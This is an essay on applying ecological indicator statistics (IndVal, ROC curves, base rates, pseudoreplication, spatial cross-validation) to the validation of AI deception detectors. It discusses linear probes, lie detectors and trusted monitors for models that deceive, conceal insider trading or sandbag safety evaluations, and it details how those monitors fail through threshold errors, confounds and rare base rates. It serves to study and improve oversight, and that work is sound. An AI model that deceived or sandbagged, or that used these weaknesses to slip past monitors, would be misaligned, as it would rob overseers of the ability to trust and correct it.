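A species may also indicate a broader condition than the one the ecologist meant to test. De Cáceres and colleagues extended IndVal to test combinations of groups as well as single groups, and Bakker applies this to oak stands that were grazed continuously, grazed only in the past, or never grazed. When Bakker tested single groups, two plants seemed to indicate stands that had never been grazed. When combinations were included, one of these plants was a better match for all currently ungrazed stands, whatever their past, and the other was no longer identified as an indicator.

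The same extension could help with the role-play problem. A team could add a third group, made up of honest models that are playing a role or writing fiction. If the flag fits the deceptive and role-playing models together better than the deceptive ones alone, it probably indicates false statements in general.

### A confusing name

Ecologists often call A "specificity", a term that means something else in medicine and machine learning. De Cáceres defines A as the estimated probability that a site belongs to the group, given that the species is there. In medical terms, this is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are true ones. B is the sensitivity. The probe in the example has a medical specificity of 14/20 = 0.70, the share of honest models it does not flag.

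The figures 0.75 and 0.70 are close only by coincidence, and they behave very differently when the mix of models changes. If 1% of models were deceptive instead of half, the specificity would still be 0.70, but the chance that a flagged model was deceptive would fall from 75% to about 3%. Ecologists usually correct A for unequal group sizes, so with two groups it is the predictive value for an even mix:

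A = sensitivity / (sensitivity + false-positive rate)

The false-positive rate is one minus the specificity. The correction stops A from depending on how many honest models the team collected. It also makes A, and therefore IndVal, look just as good for a hidden property that almost never occurs.

### Checking for luck

To find out whether luck could explain a high IndVal, the ecologist leaves the species records alone, shuffles the group labels among the sites, and calculates the index again. After many shuffles, the p-value is

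p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real data) / (1 + number of shuffles)

This permutation test screens out the flag that is raised for every model. Each shuffle gives the same IndVal of 0.5, so p is 1.

For the probe that flagged 18 deceptive and 6 honest models, one can skip the shuffling and calculate the answer exactly. A shuffle matches the real score only if at least 18 of the 24 flagged models land in the group labelled deceptive:

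p = [C(24,18)·C(16,2) + C(24,19)·C(16,1) + C(24,20)·C(16,0)] / C(40,20) ≈ 0.00012

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A result this good would occur by chance about once in 8,200 shuffles. A team that would also have accepted a signal that flags honest models should double the p-value.

The test is meaningful only if the labels don't depend on the signal. De Cáceres makes this point about ecologists who group sites by their plants and then search those same plants for indicators of the groups. Testing a language-model judge on its own labels is the same mistake.

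Researchers rarely test only one candidate, and at the usual limit of p = 0.05, about one useless candidate in twenty will pass by luck. In the floodplain data, 11 of the 33 species passed, when luck alone would account for one or two. The result from Bakker's oak stands is less convincing, because 6 of 103 species passed in the single-group analysis and luck alone would account for about five.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of candidates. The results for only three of the 11 floodplain species would remain significant after it. The imaginary probe's result might not. A large language model has dozens of layers, and a team could easily try 1,000 combinations of layer, training set and probe type. If the probe was the best of 1,000, its corrected p-value would be 0.12. The test also needs enough shuffles. With the common choice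 of 999, p can't be lower than 0.001, so no candidate out of 1,000 could pass.

Bonferroni is too strict when the candidates are nearly copies of each other, as probes on neighbouring layers often are. A better method is to recalculate every candidate's IndVal after each shuffle and keep only the highest. The team then compares its real best score with the highest scores from the shuffles. The comparison is fair as long as it includes every candidate the team tried, even those it abandoned early.

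### Sensitivity, specificity and the cutoff

IndVal in its presence-absence form needs a flag that is already on or off, but most indicators are numbers and somebody has to choose a cutoff. Murtaugh writes X for the indicator and Y for the hidden property, with Y = 1 if the property is present. For a cutoff c,

sensitivity = P(X > c | Y = 1)

specificity = P(X ≤ c | Y = 0)

Raising the cutoff lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible cutoff. The curve is a diagonal line for a useless indicator and bows well above that line for a good one. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the chance that a random true case scores above a random non-case. It depends only on the order of the scores, so researchers can calculate it without assuming a particular mathematical relationship between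 the indicator and the property.

For the 87 lakes and streams, a low acid-neutralizing capacity is the warning sign, so the flag goes up when the ordinary reading is below the cutoff. At a cutoff of 40 micromoles of charge per litre, Murtaugh found:

| | Correctly classified | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waters that turned acidic | 41 of 52 | 0.79 (sensitivity) | 0.65 to 0.89 |
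| Waters that did not | 29 of 35 | 0.83 (specificity) | 0.66 to 0.93 |

The intervals are wide even though these field data took a lot of work to collect. They are wider still in Murtaugh's other example, which uses satellite images to find ocean zones rich in plant pigment. The satellite score flagged 10 of the 12 rich zones, a sensitivity of 0.83 with an interval from 0.52 to 0.98. The score's association with the pigment had a p-value of 0.0001, but even with a p-value this small, the score could miss nearly half of the rich zones.

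Sensitivity and specificity start from cases whose true state is known. Someone using the indicator starts from a flag and wants to know whether to believe it. With π for the base rate, Bayes' theorem gives the positive predictive value (PPV):

PPV = sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity)(1 − π)]

In the sample of lakes and streams, 60% of all waters turned acidic, and 41 of the 47 flagged waters did, which gives a PPV of 0.87. In a region where only 20% of waters turn acidic, the same cutoff would have a PPV of 0.53, so almost half the flags would be wrong. Given the sampling error in the cutoff's true and false positive rates, that PPV could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.71. In the same region, 94% of unflagged waters would be safe, compared with 80% of all waters.

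Researchers can't estimate the base rate from a typical validation sample, because they usually deliberately collect similar numbers of positive and negative cases. Murtaugh advises estimating it from separate surveys of the population where people will use the indicator. No such survey exists for deception in ordinary AI use.

All of these measures also require a yes-or-no answer about the hidden property. Whether a stream's capacity falls below zero has such an answer, but many conditions are a matter of degree. Connors and Cooper (2014), in *Determining Decision Thresholds and Evaluating Indicators*, modified the ROC curve to allow for this. They tried it on the decline in Pacific salmon numbers as an indicator of endangerment, and on the biomass of detritus-eating animals as an indicator of the state of a marine ecosystem. Treating the condition as either present or absent made the indicators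 look more reliable than they were and misstated the trade-off between hits and false alarms.

Deception propensity is also a matter of degree. A team might call a model deceptive if it deceives in more than 10% of situations, but models at 9% and 11% are almost the same. A test set of only very honest and very deceptive models would leave out these borderline cases, so it would probably make the indicator look more accurate than it is.

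### Apollo Research's deception probes

The best-known figures for a deception indicator come from Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. They tried two training sets, one based on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and the other on simple role-playing scenarios.

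Cooney and colleagues, who rebuilt the contrasting-instructions version, describe how it works:

1. Researchers pair short factual statements with an instruction to be honest or an instruction to deceive.
2. They cut the last five words off each statement, presumably so that the probe cannot simply learn which statements are true.
3. They record the activations at one layer for the last five tokens (words or fragments of words) that remain, and train the probe to tell the two kinds of instruction apart.
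4. To score a new answer, they average the probe's output over all the tokens in the answer.
5. They set the threshold so that it flags 1% of answers to ordinary requests that have nothing to do with deception.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probes in more realistic settings, including ones where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations. The AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 across the test sets. With the threshold set to allow 1% false positives, the probe detected between 95% and 99% of the deceptive answers, but they concluded that probes were promising for monitoring and not yet good enough to be a robust defence.

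The AUROC compares deceptive answers with honest ones from the test sets, while the detection rate uses a threshold that flags 1% of unrelated chat, such as recipes and travel tips. That threshold might flag a much larger share of the honest answers in a tense scene about insider trading.

The detection rate also depended on how the code set the threshold. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the original rate only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The described method averages the scores within each answer and sets the threshold at the value that 1% of these averages exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the answers and used the score that 1% of tokens exceed. When they corrected this, detection on the role-playing test set fell from 96% to 73.2%. They give a corrected figure for that test set only.

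Differences in answer length may explain why this detail matters so much and why the error made the threshold too low. Single tokens vary more than averages do, so pooling them should normally make the threshold higher. But suppose that of 100 ordinary answers, 97 have 200 tokens each and low scores, and three have five tokens each and high scores. The three short answers supply only 15 of 19,415 tokens, or 0.08%, so they hardly affect a threshold based on tokens. That threshold would flag all three, making the false-positive rate 3% when the researchers believed it was 1%.

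The correction does not affect the AUROC, because changing a threshold does not change the order of the scores. The evidence that the probe ranks deceptive answers above honest ones therefore still holds. However, the correction changes the estimate of how many deceptive answers a user would catch at a given false alarm rate, which a developer would need to know when deciding whether to deploy the probe.

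### When deception is rare

Nobody knows how often deployed models deceive, but suppose they do so in one answer in 10,000. A million answers then contain 100 deceptive ones. The probe catches 73 of them at the corrected rate. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 honest answers, producing 9,999 false alarms. So 73 of the 10,072 flags are correct, or 0.7%.

The table gives the same calculation for other base rates, assuming a false-positive rate of exactly 1% for both versions of the probe. It also includes the stream indicator for comparison.

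| Base rate | Stream chemistry (0.79, 0.83) | Probe as reported (0.96, 0.99) | Probe as corrected (0.732, 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 82% | 99% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 91% | 89% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.4% | 49% | 43% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 8.8% | 6.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.95% | 0.73% |

*Share of flags that are correct. The figures in brackets are sensitivity and specificity.*

The correction from 96% to 73.2% makes little difference to these percentages, but it raises the number of deceptive answers the probe misses from 4 in every 100 to 27. When the property is rare, how far a flag can be trusted depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate. Even if the probe caught every deceptive answer, under 1% of its flags would be correct at the lowest base rate in the table.

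A flag multiplies the odds of deception by the ratio of sensitivity to the false-positive rate, which for the corrected probe is 0.732/0.01, or about 73. This is strong evidence by most standards, but if the odds start at 1 to 9,999, a flag raises them only to about 1 to 137. For half the flags to be correct at the same sensitivity, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 14,000.

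A flag that is usually wrong can still be useful. The probe reduces a million answers to about 10,000 that contain most of the deceptive ones, which saves a lot of work if a more laborious check can sort through those. But such a flag would be a bad reason to shut down an agent or accuse a model.

Some AI researchers do take the base rate into account. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict unethical actions before a model carries them out, reports precision (another name for PPV) at an assumed base rate of 8%. It counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25% of cases and at least 70% of its flags are correct. The 8% is the rate of malicious requests from users, which the benchmark uses as the closest available proxy for misbehaviour by models. At that base rate, a monitor that misses 25% of cases can meet the standard with a false-positive rate of up to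 2.8%. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, its false-positive rate would have to be about 870 times lower.

### Why a high AUROC is not enough

AUROC averages an indicator's performance over all possible thresholds, including many that no one would use. If a developer can tolerate false alarms on at most 1% of honest answers, the detector's performance at a 30% false alarm rate is irrelevant, but most of the area under the curve comes from thresholds that exceed this limit.

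Two imaginary detectors show how misleading AUROC can be. Detector A scores 50 of 1,000 honest answers above every deceptive answer and the other 950 below every deceptive answer, so its AUROC is 0.95. But a limit of 1% false positives allows only ten honest answers above the threshold, so the threshold must fall among those 50, where it is too high to catch any deceptive answers. Detector B scores half the deceptive answers above every honest answer and can't distinguish the rest from honest ones. Its AUROC is only 0.75, but it catches half the deceptive answers with no false positives.

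Real detectors have similar problems. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce what it would normally refuse. They found average AUROCs as high as 0.962, but with false positives limited to 1%, none of the detectors that read a model's internals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average.

The two measures can even disagree about whether a change is an improvement. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) compared two ways to train a probe when positive examples are scarce: using equal numbers of positive and negative examples, or using all the available negatives. For spam detectors trained on emails and tested on text messages, with ten or fewer positive examples, the extra negatives raised the average AUROC by 0.012 but lowered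 the share of spam caught at 1% false positives by about three percentage points. For honesty probes trained on the MASK benchmark, with 50 to 150 positive examples, the extra negatives raised the AUROC by only 0.007 but the share of dishonest answers caught by about four points. These differences are small, but a team that looked only at AUROC would have chosen the wrong method for text messages and seen little reason to prefer either method for honesty.

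*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses AUROC as its main measure because the study tests whether a model's activations contain information that separates lies from truths, which does not involve a threshold. AUROC seems fine for that purpose, but it can mislead readers who take it as a measure of how well a monitor would perform. The paper notes that a lie detector in real use would need strict limits on false positives and leaves this for later work.

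An indicator can also rank cases fairly well but have its threshold in the wrong place. On the models that Cooney and colleagues trained to hide things, the Apollo probe had an AUROC of 0.75 but a balanced accuracy of 0.52, barely better than guessing. If it did flag only 1% of honest answers there, it caught only about 5% of the lies. A better threshold might raise the balanced accuracy, but choosing one requires labelled examples from the new setting.

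### What a finite test can rule out

A detector that misses nothing in a test may still miss things in use. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in n independent cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. The largest miss rate that the test leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

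| Deceptive cases tested, none missed | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single miss raises the limit to roughly 4.7/n, so a team would then need about 470 cases instead of 300 to show a miss rate below 1%. Collecting that many is hard when each case needs an experiment to establish that the model was deceiving.

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms, though honest answers are easy to collect. To show that a detector's false-positive rate is below the 1 in 14,000 calculated earlier, a team would need about 41,000 honest answers with no false alarms. The team would also have to be sure that all of them were honest. If one ordinary answer in 10,000 is deceptive, 41,000 randomly collected answers would include about four deceptive ones, and flagging them would be correct.

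Thresholds come from finite samples. Suppose a team sets its threshold to flag 10 out of 1,000 ordinary answers. The few highest-scoring answers determine that threshold, so a different 1,000 answers would have produced a different one. The true false-positive rate could easily be from about 0.5% to 1.8%. According to Cooney and colleagues, the original Apollo study noted that threshold selection was unstable and that small changes, such as the choice of layer, caused large swings in the detection rate.

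These limits assume that the test cases are a random and independent sample of the cases the detector will encounter, but deception tests usually meet neither condition. Researchers construct the scenarios, so a perfect score doesn't show that the detector catches kinds of deception they did not think of. They also tend to produce many versions of each scenario. A detector that recognises one version of the insider-trading story will probably recognise the others, so 300 rewordings of ten stories may provide little more evidence than ten independent cases. With ten independent cases and no misses, the true miss rate could still be 26%.

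## Testing on independent cases and ruling out confounds

An indicator can score well just because it fits the cases researchers used to choose it. The most direct check is to test it on new cases, as ecologists did with dung beetles in South Africa's Tembe Elephant Park.

### The beetles of Tembe

The park has patches of sand forest, a threatened habitat with a closed canopy, surrounded by more open mixed woodland. When elephants damage sand forest or people clear it for firewood, mixed woodland usually replaces it. Nobody has recorded a disturbed patch recovering, so an early sign of the change would be valuable.

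In 1995 and 1996, ecologists trapped beetles every two months for a year at two sites in each of two habitats, and used IndVal to identify species typical of each habitat. McGeoch, van Rensburg and Botes (2002), in *The verification and application of bioindicators*, tested those choices 32 months later at four different sites. They trapped for only 24 hours, a twelfth of the original effort, because routine monitoring would probably allow no more effort than that.

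Eleven species had qualified in the first study, with a statistically significant IndVal above 70%, and nine scored above 70% again. *Kheper lamarcki* fell from 83% to 50% and *Onthophagus lacustris* from 76% to 63%. The ecologists discarded species whose values varied significantly between years. Eight of the eleven values rose, which is encouraging because the top scorers in a first test are usually there partly by luck and tend to score lower in a second. However, high IndVals were more common overall in 1998, so the rise may have little to do with these particular species.

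Weaker indicators were much less predictable. Across all the species caught in both periods, IndVal values from the first period explained only 15% of the variation in values from the second for mixed woodland, and 46% for sand forest.

The retest is also better evidence than the p-values from either year. Each site had five grids of traps, and the analysis appears to have counted every grid as a separate case. With only four sites, shuffling whole sites would have allowed just six arrangements of the labels, so p could not have fallen below 1/6. Testing new sites avoids this problem, though these were still in the same park. *Conservation of heterogeneity among dung beetles* compared Tembe with Sileza, another reserve in the region, and found that the beetle communities differed between reserves even within one habitat type.

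An AI team could copy the procedure by choosing a probe and its threshold on one set of models and scenarios, then testing both unchanged on models and scenarios collected later. A team that uses the second set to discard weak candidates, whether probes or beetles, needs a third set to measure how well the remaining ones work, because the second set was used to select them.

### Indicators that show the direction of change

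McGeoch and colleagues call a species with an IndVal above 70% "characteristic" of its habitat. Such a species is good evidence of what the habitat is now, but much less useful for tracking change. It may disappear quickly as the habitat deteriorates, and because it lives in only one habitat, its disappearance doesn't show what is replacing that habitat.

A "detector" species moderately prefers one habitat but also lives in others. For example, a beetle that prefers woodland but also lives in sand forest in small numbers should become more common in the sand forest as the canopy opens. A rise in its numbers there therefore suggests that the habitat is becoming more like woodland, and a fall suggests the opposite.

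The ecologists looked for species that had an IndVal of 50–70% for mixed woodland and 5–50% for sand forest in the first study, and again found eleven. They predicted that each would have a higher IndVal in disturbed sand forest outside the park than in undisturbed forest inside it. They tested this once with the undisturbed forest data from 1995–96 and once with the data from 1998, and the prediction held both times for four species.

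Four successes out of eleven is by itself weak evidence that the selection method worked, although McGeoch and colleagues conclude that it did. A species that did not respond to disturbance would pass one check about half the time. It would pass both between a quarter and half the time, because both checks use the same data from the disturbed forest. Chance alone could therefore produce three to five successes. One of the four successful species, *Catharsius tricornutus*, passed a check by only 0.27 percentage points.

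Two other results are more convincing. No species outside the predicted list behaved like a detector, and two species on the list responded strongly. In the 1998 comparison, those two species had IndVals of 1% and 9% for undisturbed forest, against 78% and 77% for disturbed forest. Choosing detectors carries a further risk because mid-range IndVals also varied most between years. A species can look like a detector in one year just because its value is unstable, so McGeoch and colleagues advise checking the variance before relying on it.

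This distinction could matter to a developer who wants to know whether each new version of a model is becoming more deceptive. A signal that appears only in flagrantly deceptive models would not reveal a gradual drift. To find one that would, a team would need models with intermediate levels of deception, such as copies saved at several points while training a model organism to deceive. AI researchers do not appear to have sorted their indicators in this way.

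### Why related cases flatter an indicator

Collecting new cases is expensive, so researchers usually hold out some of the cases they already have. In leave-one-out cross-validation, they remove one case, build the indicator from the rest, test it on the removed case, and repeat for every case. This method gives a fair estimate of the indicator's accuracy on new cases only if the cases are independent.

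Suppose a team has 100 transcripts for each of ten stories and holds out a random fifth of the transcripts. A typical held-out transcript then has about 80 others from the same story in the training set. If the model lies in most versions of some stories and few versions of others, a detector can do well by recognising the story.

Researchers who reconstruct past climates have studied this problem in detail. Foraminifera are tiny organisms whose shells accumulate in sea-floor sediment, and the mix of species depends partly on the water's temperature. Researchers record the species in recent sediment from places where they know the temperature, work out a rule that estimates temperature from the mix of species, and apply it to older sediment. They call such a rule a transfer function. One kind, the modern analogue technique, averages the temperatures of the few modern samples whose species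 mix is most similar to that of the older sample.

Places close together in the ocean tend to have similar conditions, a pattern statisticians call spatial autocorrelation. When a researcher leaves out one sample, the neighbours that remain resemble it in temperature and in many other ways. The modern analogue technique can then produce the right temperature by, in effect, matching the sample to its location.

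*The secret assumption of transfer functions* (Telford and Birks, 2005) shows how much this can mislead. In cross-validation on North Atlantic samples, the modern analogue technique and neural networks outperformed methods that model how each species responds to temperature. On South Atlantic samples, all the methods had similar predictive power. The apparent advantage came from geography, so a researcher who relied on cross-validation would have chosen a method for the wrong reason. Telford and Birks argue that most, if not all, earlier estimates overstated how well those two methods predict sea temperature.

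### Leaving out the neighbours

One solution is to remove the neighbours as well. Trachsel and Telford (2016), in *Estimating unbiased transfer-function performances in spatially structured environments*, describe the procedure, called h-block cross-validation:

1. Set one sample aside as the test case.
2. Remove every other sample within h kilometres of it.
3. Predict the test sample's temperature from the samples that remain.
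4. Repeat this for every sample and calculate the typical error.

The typical error for North Atlantic summer temperatures was about 1 °C with ordinary leave-one-out testing and 1.89 °C with h at roughly 800 km. The squared correlation between predicted and real temperatures, r², fell only from 0.99 to 0.95, so the change would look minor to anyone who saw only r².

A method for estimating July sunshine from Arctic pollen did much worse. Its r² fell from 0.81 to 0.31, and to 0.1 with a larger h. Its typical error rose from 2.3 to 4.5 percentage points of the maximum possible sunshine. Guessing the average for every site would have given an error of about 5.3. Most of the method's apparent accuracy had come from neighbouring samples.

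The difficulty is choosing h. If it is too small, the score is still flattering, and if it is too large, the method loses so much data that it looks worse than it is. Trachsel and Telford compare three ways to choose:

- Find the h at which the cross-validated error matches the error on a distant test set, such as the South Atlantic.
- Measure the distance at which the errors of a simple model stop resembling one another.
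- Use simulated data to find the distance at which the neighbours' unfair help disappears.

In a worked example in *H-block cross-validation* (Trachsel and Telford, 2025), the three methods gave reasonably close distances of 761, 794 and 600 km.

A distant test set can make a method look worse than it is. The South Atlantic may contain species that look identical to northern ones but respond differently to temperature, and other conditions there also differ. A poor result could therefore mean either that the method relied on neighbouring samples or that the relationship between species and temperature is different there.

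### Predicting random data

Telford and Birks also developed a test for whether a transfer function has any skill. The researcher generates a random map with the same spatial structure as the real variable, so that nearby places have similar values, but with no connection to the species. The researcher then measures how well the method predicts this map. In their 2005 simulations, the expected r² could be high, although most researchers had assumed it would be near zero.

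The real result therefore has to beat the results from many random maps. *Evaluation of transfer functions in spatially structured environments* (Telford and Birks, 2009) applied this standard to recently published transfer functions and found that some had no predictive power.

Guiot and de Vernal (2011), in *Is spatial autocorrelation introducing biases in the apparent accuracy of paleoclimatic reconstructions?*, offered a different explanation. A smooth random map can resemble the real temperature map by chance, and a method that really tracks temperature will then also predict the random map fairly well.

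Trachsel and Telford tested this by comparing the method's r² for a random map with the r² between that map and the real temperatures. The two should be about the same if accidental resemblance is the whole explanation. When they left the nearby samples in, the method's r² was higher. The excess shrank as they removed samples from a wider area, so it must have come from the nearby samples. This comparison is also their third way of choosing h, which they set to the distance at which the two r² values agree. It seems a good answer to the objection, because it measures how far the method's r² exceeds what accidental resemblance would produce.

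### What counts as one case

Related cases also make a result look more certain than it is. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, gives the example of an ecologist who tests whether maple leaves decompose faster in a lake at a depth of 1 metre or 10 metres by placing eight bags of leaves at each depth. If all eight bags at each depth are in one spot, a significant difference is evidence only that the two spots differ, and two spots at the same depth might differ just as much.

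Hurlbert uses the term pseudoreplication for treating those bags as eight independent tests of the effect of depth. The bags are more like measuring instruments, and the locations are the real cases. Hurlbert found pseudoreplication in 27% of the 176 experimental field studies he reviewed, and in 48% of those that used statistical tests to draw conclusions.

When the question is about models, transcripts from the same model are like the bags and don't count as independent cases. A team might collect 5,000 transcripts from one deceptive model and 5,000 from one honest model, and find that a probe's average score differs between them. It would then know a lot about those two models, but any two models may differ for reasons unrelated to deception. The team would have only one case of each kind for testing whether the probe separates deceptive models from honest ones.

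The right unit depends on the claim. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) treats the model as the unit when a study compares models, and the prompt condition when a study varies prompts within one model. A team with only one model can therefore still draw valid conclusions about it. Twenty years after the original paper, Hurlbert likewise pointed out that valid tests exist for some experiments without replicated treatments.

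When cases come in groups of equal size, a standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent cases they are worth:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of cases, m is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same group. If ρ is 0, grouping makes no difference. If ρ is 1, all the cases in a group give the same result, so each group counts as one case.

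Cooney and colleagues built 13 model organisms for testing lie detectors. Suppose a team collects 100 deceptive transcripts from each of 13 models, and the intraclass correlation ρ is 0.3. The effective sample size is 1,300 / (1 + 99 × 0.3), or about 42. If a detector catches 90% of the lies, treating the transcripts as independent gives a 95% margin of error of 1.6 percentage points, but accounting for their correlation gives about 9.

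| Correlation within a model | 13 models, 100 transcripts each | 13 models, 1,000 transcripts each | 26 models, 100 transcripts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,300 | 13,000 | 2,600 |
| 0.05 | 218 | 255 | 437 |
| 0.1 | 119 | 129 | 239 |
| 0.3 | 42 | 43 | 85 |
| 1 | 13 | 13 | 26 |

*Effective number of independent transcripts.*

At a correlation of 0.3, collecting ten times as many transcripts from the same models adds almost nothing to the effective sample size, while doubling the number of models doubles it. An effective sample size of 42 means that the average is about as precise as one based on 42 transcripts from 42 different models. The team still has only 13 models, so any claim about which models are deceptive rests on 13 cases.

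In practice, nobody knows ρ in advance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends estimating the uncertainty directly from the data:

SE² (clustered) = SE² (naive) + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum runs over every ordered pair of different cases i and j in the same group, s is a case's score, and s̄ is the average of all scores. If cases in a group tend to score above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

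This correction works poorly when there are few groups. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites a standard minimum of about 50 groups. It warns that with 11 to 20 models, a significance test that should give 5% false positives may give 8% to 12%. A study of 13 models would be in that range, so a marginal result calls for extra caution.

Some AI researchers already avoid counting related answers as independent cases. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and every answer to them as one unit. For one of its measurements, counting each answer separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

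### A lie detector that recognised the model

A larger sample will not help if a confound, some factor other than deception, separates the two groups. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* (Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, 2026) reports a serious confound in a proposed method for detecting sandbagging.

The method needs no access to the suspect model's activations. It represents each answer as an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises a text, and trains a probe to separate the embeddings of deceptive and honest texts. When the test mixed texts from different models, the probe's recall (sensitivity) was 89% (95% confidence interval 82% to 94%). When the honest and deceptive texts came from the same model, recall fell to 2% (interval 0% to 8%).

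The probe had learned which model wrote the text. Models differ recognisably in wording and layout, so if one model supplies most of the deceptive examples, a probe can identify that model's text without learning anything about deception. Lin and colleagues confirmed this by giving probes only honest texts from two models. The probes still told the two models' texts apart with high accuracy.

Even a partial imbalance can be misleading. Suppose model A writes 90 of 100 honest texts and 10 of 100 deceptive ones, and model B writes the rest. A detector that flags everything from model B has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.90. But it can't distinguish honest from deceptive texts by the same model, so its balanced accuracy is 0.50 for each model. Testing on randomly held-out texts would not expose this, because they would have the same imbalance.

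Lin and colleagues found a similar confound in trusted monitoring, in which a model that researchers trust rates how suspicious another model's output looks. The ratings were strongly correlated with whether the answer was wrong (absolute correlation 0.66), so they are little help in telling sandbagging from honest ignorance.

These results concern methods that read a model's output, so they do not show that probes on a model's activations make the same mistake. There is some evidence that activation probes can also rely on superficial features. *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes*, a LessWrong post, used Apollo Research's sandbagging examples, which a 70-billion-parameter model had written, and trained probes on the activations of other models as they processed the text. Even with a 1-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.99 to 1.00 on examples from the same data set.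 The small model had not written the answers, so the probe can't have been detecting that model's intention to deceive and was probably using the format or style of the text.

In *Same Question, Different Lies*, Lin and colleagues propose another way to detect sandbagging, which is to ask a model the same question in several wordings and measure how much its answers differ. They reason that a model without the ability will make similar mistakes each time, while a sandbagging model has to choose how to appear weak each time. This method caught 67% of sandbagging with a false-positive rate of 5%. It is less vulnerable to the identity confound because it compares a model's answers with one another. But models may also differ in how consistent they are when honest, and an honest model that guesses at random when it lacks the answer could look like a sandbagger, so this method needs the same controls.

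### Controls for a deception detector

Lin and colleagues recommend the first three controls below. The other two are standard statistical practice, adapted here to groups of related AI cases.

- **Same-model pairs.** Collect honest and deceptive answers from the same model, ideally to the same questions. Calculate the detector's accuracy within each model before averaging across models.
- **Honest-versus-honest comparisons.** Find out how well the detector separates two models that are both honest. This gives the score that it can reach from model identity alone.
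- **Matched correctness.** Compare deliberate wrong answers with honest wrong answers, so that the detector gains nothing by recognising errors.
- **Shuffled labels.** Run the permutation test on whole models, training the detector again after each shuffle.
- **Whole groups held out.** Keep every transcript from some models and some scenarios out of training, and test only on those.

Same-model pairs can introduce a new confound. An instruction or extra training usually makes the model deceptive in half the cases, and the detector may learn to recognise that instruction or training instead of the deception. A team could reduce this risk by giving the honest cases an equally unusual but harmless instruction. With model organisms, the team could give honest copies the same amount of extra training on harmless material.

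Shuffling the labels of individual transcripts would be too lenient, because transcripts from the same model would get different labels. A detector that identifies the model instead of detecting deception would do well on the real data and badly on the shuffled data, so it would pass. Shuffling the labels of whole models fixes this but requires enough models. With three deceptive and three honest models, there are only 20 possible arrangements, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.05. With four of each, there are 70, which lowers it to 0.014. A team that tried 1,000 candidate probes and used the Bonferroni correction would need at least nine of each for any probe to pass at the usual 5% level.

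Holding out whole groups is the AI counterpart of removing nearby samples, and AI researchers sometimes do it. Hopkins and colleagues, for example, trained detectors on half their types of lie and tested them on the rest. Ecologists can measure nearness in kilometres, but models and scenarios are related in other ways. Two models may share a developer or a starting point, and two scenarios may come from the same template. Researchers could start by holding out narrow groups, such as paraphrases of one prompt, and then widen the groups to whole scenarios, templates and finally families of models, until the score stops falling.

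Each widening leaves less data for training. With 13 models and ten scenarios, there are 130 combinations. To test on one combination without having trained on its model or its scenario, a team must leave out 21 of the other 129 and train on the remaining 108. If the score falls, the smaller training set may be part of the reason. The team can estimate how much it contributes by retraining with 21 combinations removed at random instead.

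## Why an indicator that works in one setting can fail in another

Holding out whole groups of cases shows how well an indicator works in settings like those already in the data. It may still fail in a different kind of setting, even if the validation was sound. Ecologists see this often, because the same species can tolerate different conditions in different places.

### Six seabed species in three seas

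European regulators judge the condition of coastal waters partly by the animals living in the seabed. They use lists that give each species a fixed rating, from sensitive to tolerant, and grade a site by the ratings of the species found there. One stress of interest is organic matter in the sediment, which feeds these animals at low levels and harms them in excess.

Zettler, Proffitt and colleagues (2013), in *On the Myths of Indicator Species*, tested whether it makes sense to give a species a fixed sensitivity rating. They pooled 5,468 records from the North Sea and the Baltic with 361 from two Italian lagoons, and chose six widespread species (three worms, two bivalves and a small crustacean). Existing lists disagreed about some of them. A German system rates the lagoon cockle as very sensitive, while another European index rates it as tolerant.

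For each range of salinity, they modelled how a species' abundance changed with the sediment's grain size or organic content. They modelled the 95th percentile of abundance instead of the average because many other factors can make a species scarce at an otherwise suitable site.

One study found no general relationship between species and sediment that held across salinities, and half the species responded differently in different seas. On exposed Baltic coasts, the lagoon cockle rarely lived in sand with more than 5% organic matter, but in sheltered Baltic waters it was abundant at levels up to 20%. In fully marine water, the worm *Travisia forbesii* lived only in clean medium sand, but in brackish water it also lived in fine sand.

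The evidence for these two species is weaker than it sounds. The fitted curves matched the data poorly for three of the six species, including these two, so Zettler and colleagues relied on plots of the raw records. They also left out other variables that could matter, such as contamination. The study gives good reason to distrust a single list for all of Europe, but it doesn't establish what the rating in each sea should be.

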